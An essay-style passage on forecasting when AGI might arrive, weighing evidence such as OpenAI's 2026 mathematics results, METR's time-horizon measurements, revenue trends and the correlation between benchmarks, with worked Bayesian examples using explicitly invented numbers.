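Many mathematicians worry that understanding won't follow. In September, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks, and that this could end lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The letter is mainly about how companies use their models, so it is only indirect evidence on whether the models can form concepts.

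### When a task needs less than we thought

Language models could have proved the theorems without forming any new concepts. A participant in a live discussion between Tsvi and Demski suggested that models could reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. This might include many theorems that people have failed to prove for decades.

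Tsvi thinks people who see an impressive result tend to conclude only that the model is more intelligent than they thought. He thinks they should also conclude that the task needs less intelligence than they thought, and he calls this the "missing update".

Suppose a sceptic in 2025 thought there was a 10% chance that models would be able to form concepts by late 2026, and an 80% chance that proofs like these require that ability. Suppose too that the sceptic treated the two questions as independent. These numbers and the probabilities in the third column are invented.

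| Possibility | Before | Probability of the proofs | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can form concepts | 10% | 0.8 | 43% |
| They can't, and such proofs require it | 72% | 0 | 0% |
| They can't, but such proofs don't require it | 18% | 0.6 | 57% |

The sceptic should move from 10% to 43%, which is a large change, but it is still more likely that the proofs were possible without new concepts. If the sceptic had been 95% sure that such proofs require new concepts, the same results should have moved them to 75%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how sure sceptics were that the task would reveal the ability, which they rarely wrote down in 2025.

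OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which failed on roughly 3,600 of them, but the company hasn't said which ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to publish the failures, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the model did much worse on problems that experts expected to need new concepts, this would support Tsvi's view. The experts could be wrong about what an unsolved problem needs, but they could classify the problems without knowing the results.

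Tsvi also proposed that current AI can be at most two of three things in any one performance: interesting, better than humans, or general. The October results challenge this rule but don't clearly refute it. They are interesting, people had failed to obtain many of them for decades, and they cover most areas of mathematics. But by "general", Tsvi means that the performance reflects understanding that applies across different domains, and he could reasonably count all of mathematics as one domain.

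### Whether the proofs are correct

The evidence is weaker if the proofs are wrong. Some come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, while the Hindustan Times counts 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Sutherland expects most results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

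OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure is weak evidence of the final error rate because experts had hardly begun to read the rest.

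Human mathematicians make mistakes too. When the start-up Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages, into Lean, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

A computer check also has a weakness, because the Lean version may not match the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a \$1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct but different solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

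This is less of a worry for the zeta result. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

For a forecaster, the errors probably matter less than the question about concepts. Despite the three withdrawals, the model has solved or made progress on more than a hundred open problems, even if only the results with Lean versions turn out to be correct.

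But a claim that only a small group can examine should count for much less. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### How much the model did alone

Tsvi's second sign is insightful science that a model does on its own. OpenAI says a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, people contributed very little after choosing the problems.

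However, OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and it says the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure. It is therefore especially hard to judge whether AI produced that result, the most impressive in the release, "on its own".

Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspect that the model came up with some of the problems. Some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If they are right, this is better evidence for Tsvi's sign than another proof would be, since choosing good questions is a large part of doing insightful science. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

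The dispute over the Navier–Stokes solution is about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about \$15 million on computing power to find a solution. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the allegation is true, the solution is still an achievement but much weaker evidence of independent insight.

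Outside pure mathematics, Anthropic used Claude to discover weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of \$100,000. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt telling the model that its users didn't want "low hanging fruit". Claude may have done all the technical work, but people chose the subject and pushed Claude towards harder findings. Graduate students get this kind of help from supervisors and are still credited with their research. It is unclear from Tsvi's wording whether Claude should get the same credit.

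A sign can lose most of its value as evidence if we don't know how much people helped. Suppose the probability that an AI makes a certain discovery alone is 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 5. Suppose also that the probability that it makes the discovery with decisive human help is 0.3 either way, a ratio of 1. Someone who sees the discovery but can't tell how it was made has to add the probabilities, which gives 0.8 against 0.4, a ratio of only 2.

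### Learning from less data

The number in the sign about training data doesn't match what Tsvi meant, even after he raised it, although this sign looks the most precise. He meant that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40 couldn't match today's best models.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that this person has read 1,500 books of 100,000 words each and that a current model trains on 10 trillion words. Ten times the person's reading is 1.5 billion words, about 1/6,700 of what the model trains on. The original wording would allow the model 33 billion words, so a model could satisfy it while training on 22 times as much text as Tsvi intended.

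It is also unclear what counts as data. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers may produce a huge number of attempts. If these attempts count, the sign becomes much harder to satisfy. If they don't, a developer could satisfy it by replacing most of the human text with practice. A judge would need a full account of the training, but OpenAI didn't even disclose the model's name for the October release, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

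Demski's argument suggests an intermediate test. He thinks a larger effort than the BabyLM Challenge might match or exceed GPT-4 using about as much language as a person encounters. GPT-4 is a fixed target, unlike "current" models, and the experiment's budget would be easy to report. If a well-funded attempt failed badly, this would count against Demski's view that the gap in data efficiency mostly reflects where developers have put their effort.

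### Business, games and software

Wyeth said in July 2025 that a high-school student would run a vending business better than Claude, and that no language model had finished Pokémon with a fixed set of tools. Google's Gemini had finished the game, but people had adapted its tools while it played, which he considered cheating.

Other commenters weren't convinced that these failures showed a lack of agency. One pointed out that poor vision is a large part of the problem in Pokémon, and that Claude seemed to make some of its bad business decisions knowingly. Another was impressed that a model could play at all without training on such tasks. Wyeth replied that we should test a general agent on exactly the tasks it wasn't trained for.

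If Wyeth is right about this, a good result on Pokémon or vending machines would mean much less once a developer had trained a model on those tasks. A better version of the sign would use a game released after the developer had finished training the model, and would give the model the same tools throughout. It would also describe the screen in text, so that the model's ability to interpret images doesn't affect the result. For a test of running a business, the judge could set the starting money, the length of the trial and the profit that counts as success, and let customers try to talk the model into bad deals.

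The proofs from 2026 are weak evidence for either sign. A model proving a theorem can work for a long time without losing track, which also matters in business, but the task doesn't test whether the model can resist people who try to trick it into giving a discount.

Wyeth's software sign is clearer because it includes a number. The commenter who asked for specifics suggested a tougher version, in which AI often completes messy tasks that take a skilled person a week and checks with whoever set the task when something is ambiguous. METR's time horizons are the obvious measure. However, Wyeth didn't choose a success rate, and a model's time horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

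Quanta Magazine describes a project that would have taken a person far longer than 16 hours. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, producing about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Experts concluded that the translation worked. Anthropic said in November that it could now do the same in 30 hours. As recently as May, a paper from Meta claiming to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks had been full of errors.

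This easily exceeds Wyeth's number, but the task may not count as "realistic". The agents started from a complete proof and could use Lean to find exactly which steps were wrong. Most software projects have unclear requirements, and a program can pass every test without doing what the customer wanted. The project is strong evidence that AI can manage very long tasks when it can check its own work, but much weaker evidence that it can manage tasks with unclear requirements or incomplete tests.

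Another commenter thought it would take until 2026 to get a first reasonable look at what training for agency could achieve, and until 2027 to see its real limits. On that view, failures in 2025 were weak evidence about when AGI would arrive, but the same failures in 2027 would be a good reason to expect it later. Someone replied that he was at least 50% sure this would happen about twice as fast. Both forecasts were more useful than a sign without a date, because they give a date after which continued failure should start to matter.

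### Writing a sign that people can use

A sign is usable if people can observe it and the forecaster has written down a date, a judge and a likelihood ratio before the result is known. Here is one way to rewrite Tsvi's sign about concepts, again with invented numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Judges compare 50 new definitions from AI-written mathematics with 50 from human papers of the same year, and rate at least 20 of the AI definitions above the median human one |
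| Limit on human help | The developer publishes its prompts and logs, and no person suggested the definitions |
| Date | By the end of 2028 |
| Judge | Five mathematicians whom both sides accept in advance and who have no ties to an AI company |
| Likelihood ratio | A probability of 0.6 if AGI arrives by 2039 and 0.15 if it doesn't, so a ratio of 4 |

The judges shouldn't know which definitions came from AI. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, and the Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Judges with strong feelings about AI, or about bad writing, could easily rate a definition by its source, so someone should first rewrite all 100 in the same style. Counting citations would be simpler, but a boycott would lower the count even if the concepts were good.

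First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, already had some of these features. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that experts outside the company set ten research problems that they had solved themselves. After feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its model's attempts were likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about was wrong. This is a good reason not to let a developer judge its own results. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* adds that OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning. A stricter version would fix the prompts in advance.

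A positive result would raise a 20% forecast to 50%. A negative result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 0.85, would lower it to about 11%. A forecaster who writes down both probabilities in advance can calculate both updated forecasts before seeing the result.

Judging errors can change these figures substantially. Suppose the judges are wrong 10% of the time, in either direction. They would then report a positive result with probability 0.58 if AGI arrives by 2039 and 0.22 if it doesn't. The ratio falls from 4 to 2.6, and a positive result raises the forecast only to about 40%. If the judges are wrong 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.9. A sign with easily disputed wording has the same problem, because people may be wrong about whether it has appeared.

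Betting is one way to make people agree on the details. Wyeth offered the *AI 2027* team a cash bet on his software sign, but they didn't accept. Any bet would have needed a deadline, a success rate and someone to decide what "realistic" meant.

Forecasters can still give different ratios for the same sign. If Wyeth had started at 25%, the 75% he named for competent agency would imply a ratio of at least 9. Tsvi, who doesn't think such agency would show that AGI is close, would presumably give a ratio near 1. Even if both accepted the same judge and the same result, Wyeth would change his forecast much more than Tsvi would.

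## Estimating how far general evidence should move the forecast

Few forecasters write down a likelihood ratio for general evidence, such as better software or a rising index, before they update their timelines on it. But every update implies a ratio, which anyone can calculate from the forecasts before and after.

### The ratio behind a changed forecast

Tsvi asked people with short timelines for something like this in 2026, while arguing with a commenter named Eli under a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tsvi said a sensible forecast for AGI ten or twenty years ago would have been very wide. He argued that anyone whose forecast is now concentrated in the next few years must have seen something that ruled out most later dates, so they should be able to name it.

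He gave the example of a forecaster who puts 80% on AGI being more than 15 years away and, five years later, puts 50% on AGI within ten years. Both forecasts have the same deadline, so the probability of AGI by that date has risen from 20% to 50%. The odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:1, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.

The ratio is at least 4, because five years without AGI count slightly against the early dates. If the forecaster had spread the 20% evenly over the 15 years, a third of it would be gone, leaving a 14% chance for the next ten years. Raising that to 50% takes a ratio of 6.

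Greenblatt names the evidence that changed his own forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is short for software engineering), he raises his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which multiplies the odds by a little over 2. He does so because AI can now often complete enormous programming tasks, provided they are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. He also warns that his guesses are unstable.

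Tsvi would once have put the probability of AGI within the following five or ten years at less than 2%, and now puts it at about 5%. If he would have given the same probability back then to the decade now ahead, his ratio is at least 2.6, about the same as Greenblatt's.

Eli's evidence was that AI agents can already do almost all the mental work people spend their time on, or are a few doublings of METR's time horizon away from doing it. Tsvi asked why this implied that researchers were close to having the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery. A forecaster answering him has to estimate how strongly success on ordinary tasks indicates that researchers are close to those ideas, and how far the trend in time horizons is likely to continue.

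### Working through the missing update

Tsvi's "missing update", that a task may need less intelligence than we thought, can greatly weaken a success as evidence about AI.

Let G be the claim that current methods have most of what AGI needs, and S the claim that AI can do a certain kind of task only if G is true. Suppose a forecaster gives G a 10% chance and S a 70% chance, treats them as independent, and then sees AI succeed at the task. The probabilities of success below are invented, and the 0.02 allows for a fluke or a misjudged result.

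| Possibility | Before | Probability of success | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods have most of what AGI needs; task requires it | 7% | 0.8 | 23% |
| Methods lack it; task requires it | 63% | 0.02 | 5% |
| Methods have it; task doesn't require it | 3% | 0.6 | 7% |
| Methods lack it; task doesn't require it | 27% | 0.6 | 65% |

The probability of G rises from 10% to 30%, while that of S falls from 70% to 28%, so the forecaster should change their mind even more about the task than about AI. If they had been certain that the task required G, the same success would have raised the probability of G to 82%.

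If it is certain that the task requires G, success is 40 times as likely with G as without it. Allowing a 30% chance that the task doesn't require G cuts this likelihood ratio to 3.8. Most of the disagreement about an impressive result could come from different estimates of that chance, even between people who started with the same view of AI.

A second success on the same kind of task adds much less. The forecaster already thinks the task probably doesn't require G, so the probability of G rises only from 30% to 36%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

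Tsvi had also suggested that even people with short timelines agree that language models mostly reproduce what is in their training data. Eli disagreed, at least if this meant the text the models first learn from. He thought most of their problem-solving ability comes from practice on problems with checkable answers. If so, a system without G has less human work to copy, and the 0.6 in the last row of the table may be too high. Halving it to 0.3 would raise the estimate for G to 44% instead of 30%.

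The missing update can also be too convenient. Someone who decides after every success that the task must have been easy will never raise G, so the probability of S has to come before the result. (Changing the threshold afterwards is a form of selective updating.)

It also gives a reason to expect earlier dates. If many tasks need less general intelligence than we thought, AI research may be one of them, and AI could then do much of the work of finding the missing ideas. Tsvi answers, as in his debate with Demski, that AI speeds up the wrong kind of research. He also mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If AI did three quarters of the research instantly and the other quarter took as long as before, the whole would go only four times as fast.

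He already thought a speed-up of 1.5 or 2 times was reasonable to expect. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed fits that expectation, so it should change his forecast very little. The finding was more surprising to Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and to METR's own team, according to thezvi.

### When several results are really one

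Forecasters often support a short timeline by listing areas where AI has improved, such as mathematics, programming and science questions. Suppose five benchmark scores rise in a year, and each rise is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Multiplying the five ratios gives 32, which would raise a 20% forecast to 89%.

This is correct only if the results are independent given each hypothesis. Whether we knew that AGI was near or knew that it was far off, learning that one score had risen would have to leave our expectations for the other four unchanged. That is implausible, because a better model usually raises many scores at once.

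Suppose instead that the scores share a common cause, which is whether AI improves across the board that year. The probability of such a year is 0.875 if AGI is near and 0.375 if it isn't. Each score has a 0.9 chance of rising in such a year and a 0.1 chance in other years. A single rise then has a probability of 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio for one rise is still 2. But the ratio for all five rising is only 2.3, because after one or two rises we can already be fairly sure what kind of year it was. The five rises move the forecast from 20% to 37%, and adding more rising scores would leave it at 37%.

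We can use data to check how close AI results are to this extreme. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. They gave each system one score for ability and each task one score for difficulty. After rescaling, the ability scores almost exactly reproduced METR's chart of time horizons.

They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less evidence than independent attempts would. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Passing the same test eight times is therefore much less than eight times the evidence of passing it once.

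These were all software tasks, so the result doesn't prove that one general factor explains performance in every kind of intellectual work. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tasks, but a method that produces a single score can't by itself show that a single score is enough to describe a model's capabilities.

The index seems to contain much the same information as METR's time horizons, so a forecaster who has already counted one trend learns little more from the other. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. A gain of 15 points a year would therefore mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, which is about the rate METR has measured.

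The factor is not completely general. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that speech-recognition scores in 2013 gave no indication that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Separate systems performed those two tasks, whereas one language model now takes all the tests, so scores probably move together more than they used to. But METR recently found that models were still much weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. Results on judgement tasks are therefore more useful to a forecaster than another programming score, which is easier to predict from what we already know.

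*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that independent trends in computing power, benchmark scores and time horizons can increase confidence when they agree. However, these three trends are not independent, because growth in computing power is one of the main causes of the other two.

Revenue is more likely to be separate evidence, because a company can't earn it by training a model on the test. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in one quarter of 2026, which would be growth of about 8,000% if it continued for a year. Very few companies of that size have ever grown by even 100% a year.

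The revenue growth was extraordinary, but its likelihood ratio depends on how surprising it would be if AGI were far off. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi put his median around 2075 and wrote in the same paragraph that language models should already be able to make a lot of money. On his view, high revenue is likely whether AGI is near or far off. He presumably didn't expect growth this fast, so it should still be some evidence that AGI is near.

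Investment can be evidence against AGI being near. AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job as people do. The evidence is weak, because a company might still train these skills for the income in the meantime, but it is a good reason not to treat all spending on AI as a sign that AGI is close.

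Other people's forecasts aren't independent evidence either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several well-known forecasters who had become much more alarmed by November, and calls METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence. If three of them shortened their timelines because of that report, someone who has already counted the report shouldn't count the three shorter timelines as additional observations. The four METR researchers who worked at Anthropic are a partial exception, because they saw evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

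Tsvi noticed a related problem in his own conversations, where people gave him many different reasons for expecting AGI soon. The variety could mean that the case is overwhelming, but he thought it might also mean that all the reasons rested on one assumption, or that people believed the conclusion first and found reasons later. He also knew that he had talked to a heavily selected group.

### How METR measures time horizons

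Time horizons are probably the most influential general evidence about AI progress. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR usually reports the horizon at a 50% success rate.

To find it, METR pays software engineers to attempt each task while someone times them, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability p that the system completes a task of length t:

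$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here α is higher for more capable systems, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The same curve gives the horizon at 80%, which Naam puts at four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates of models' 50% time horizons: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

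METR (2026) describes a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts later growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

By 2026, the best systems were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails as well as ones it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considered estimates above about 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then.

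The human times are also less certain for long tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

### Extending the trend

Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000. To reach a target of T hours, the horizon would have to double log₂(T/16) times.

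| Length of task | Doublings needed | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 14 months (June 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |

Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR's own extrapolation that year put the 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Both dates in the first row are earlier than this range.

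The starting point matters almost as much as the doubling time. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings. Those doublings would take 15 months on the faster trend and 26 on the slower one, so a forecaster should estimate the date from the whole interval instead of a single starting number.

Choosing a doubling time from recent data is also hard because estimates of the recent speed-up differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Over eight months of progress in two* does a similar calculation, but puts the break at Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and gets a speed-up of 4.28 times. That larger figure depends heavily on a jump over two months. A forecaster who extended it would be assuming that one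 unusually large improvement was typical of future progress.

There is also a reason to expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise on problems. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, and the post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its median forecast is still about three years to AGI.

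### Whether the trend will hold

In the thread with Tsvi, Eli compared time horizons with Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Claiming in 1995 that Moore's law would continue was in some sense confident, but Eli thought the burden of proof lay more with anyone who said it would stop. Tsvi replied that Moore's law does have an end, which we can roughly predict from physics because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom.

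Nobody has an equally good theory of where time horizons would stop growing, so some critics have tried to estimate the limit from the data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's results up to November 2025 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later flattens. In their fit, growth in the horizon had already begun to slow after a turning point on 6 June 2025.

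That curve has not predicted well. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its turning point, and even two months after that point, GPT-5's horizon was only about three hours. If the curve passed close to GPT-5, its ceiling should have been no more than about six hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that, although the low end of the estimate's interval, five hours, would just fit under the ceiling.

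Ge and colleagues have a better argument than the single curve. They think progress came from two technologies that multiply each other's effects: basic language models, which had begun to level off by late 2024, and training in step-by-step reasoning, whose turning point they put in June 2026. Each technology follows its own sigmoid, but the product can look exponential as long as each new technology takes off before the last one flattens. Continued growth would then require further breakthroughs. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are.

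METR's newest results are some evidence that growth hadn't levelled off by autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update for METR. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But we can't learn much about whether a curve is flattening from a few months of growth after June 2026, especially when the measurements are this noisy.

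Extrapolation can also underestimate the pace of progress. Researchers measured the length of tasks that AI can do without first writing out its reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). Using data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The trend predicted poorly even a few months ahead, so doubts about a trend are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions.

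### Whether the yardstick is sound

Other critics accept the trend but question the measurements behind it. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although few people attempted each task and some of them failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with these uncertainties included. If the human times were systematically off by as much as they vary between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

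The doubling time, though, never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If the doubling time is four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the dates by about five months. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which outsiders can't check without more data from METR.

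Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and METR's method works well over the whole range of tasks. But METR's software tasks only go up to about 30 hours. Longer tasks might contain another flat stretch, which systems would cross quickly, or a steep one that would hold them up for years. The 2,000-hour row of the table doesn't include either possibility.

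It isn't clear what a horizon of 2,000 hours would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. Thomas Kwa led the 2025 study that introduced time horizons. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or would have to do the whole job alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over several exchanges.

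### Benchmarks and real work

The most serious criticism is that tasks with automatic scoring differ too much from real work. Developers can train models on problems with checkable answers far more easily than on choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to confirm. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

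Naam compares the benchmark trend with data on how AI companies use their own models. He estimates that in real work, AI has an 80% success rate on tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long.

If the gap stayed the same, exponential growth would make up for it fairly soon. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the 2,000-hour horizon from August 2028 to about April 2030 on the faster trend, and from May 2030 to April 2033 on the slower one. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which is more worrying for anyone relying on the trend. OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

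Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while someone who knows the particular code well may be up to ten times faster. Dividing 33 and 41 by ten leaves a gap of about two doublings, or eight months on the faster trend. But ten is the upper end of the estimates, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

People may also give AI harder and messier work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of any given length. This could explain some of the slow growth in OpenAI's figures, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

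A forecaster who expects AI research itself to lead to AGI should give most weight to data like Naam's, because work inside AI companies is closer to what matters for that forecast than any benchmark. METR's report on Anthropic also concerns real research, and suggests that AI speeds it up considerably despite failing at many tasks. The two are compatible, because an assistant that can work alone for only 16 minutes may still save a researcher hours every day.

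METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but that conclusion isn't secure. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much came from AI.

### The AI 2027 model and faster-than-exponential growth

The timeline model behind the scenario *AI 2027* goes further than the table above, and Kwa accepts one reason for this. AGI should be able to do tasks of any length that a person can, so its horizon would in effect be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so at some point growth would have to become faster than exponential (superexponential).

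We have very little data on how much faster each doubling is than the one before. Kwa's main criticism is that the model's results depend heavily on this one parameter. For example, suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only 4/(1 − r) months in total.

| Each doubling takes | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | No limit |
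|---|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 14 months | 28 months | Never |
| 95% of the last | 13 months | 24 months | 80 months |
| 90% of the last | 12 months | 21 months | 40 months |
| 85% of the last | 11 months | 18 months | 27 months |

The four versions differ by only three months on when AI will reach the 167-hour horizon, a difference well within the noise of METR's measurements. Yet the forecasts in the last column range from a little over two years to never. Waiting another year and checking which version fits best would hardly help, so forecasters have to choose by reasoning about what happens as AI approaches human ability.

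The record of the original scenario is mixed. Naam reports that it had AI doing months-long software tasks by November 2026, and tasks of over a year before 2028. He compares this with Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's index, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He finds that the scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100 when measured against real work inside AI companies. The scenario had warned that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot. But Mowshowitz considers the speed-up of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

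If horizons are shorter than in the scenario but research is speeding up sooner, the horizon may not be a good measure of how much AI helps with research. The model would then need evidence about the speed-up as a separate input.

### From a time horizon to a probability of AGI

To forecast AGI from any of these trends, a forecaster must first specify what horizon AGI requires. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had been wrong to read METR's study as confirming AGI within five years, because the study showed little about AGI beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

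A forecaster can make the missing step explicit by returning to G, the claim that current methods have most of what AGI needs. Suppose the trend has a 70% chance of holding until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, and that AGI arrives at that point if G is true. If G is false or the trend fails first, suppose AGI has a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which is about what Davidson's central calendar-year prior gives for 2027 through 2030.

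| Probability of G | Probability of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10%, before the success | 8% |
| 30%, after the success, allowing for the missing update | 22% |
| 82%, after the success, if the task certainly required G | 58% |

Switching between doubling times of four and seven months changes none of these figures, because both trends reach 2,000 hours before the end of 2030. The doubling time matters more if AGI needs a longer horizon. The faster trend would reach 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, in September 2029, and the slower one in April 2032.

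Tsvi could therefore accept METR's fastest trend and still forecast less than 10% by the end of 2030. Someone as confident as Eli could assume a doubling time of eight months instead of four and lower their forecast only slightly. At that rate, a 2,000-hour requirement would still be met before the end of 2030.

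## Preventing selective updating

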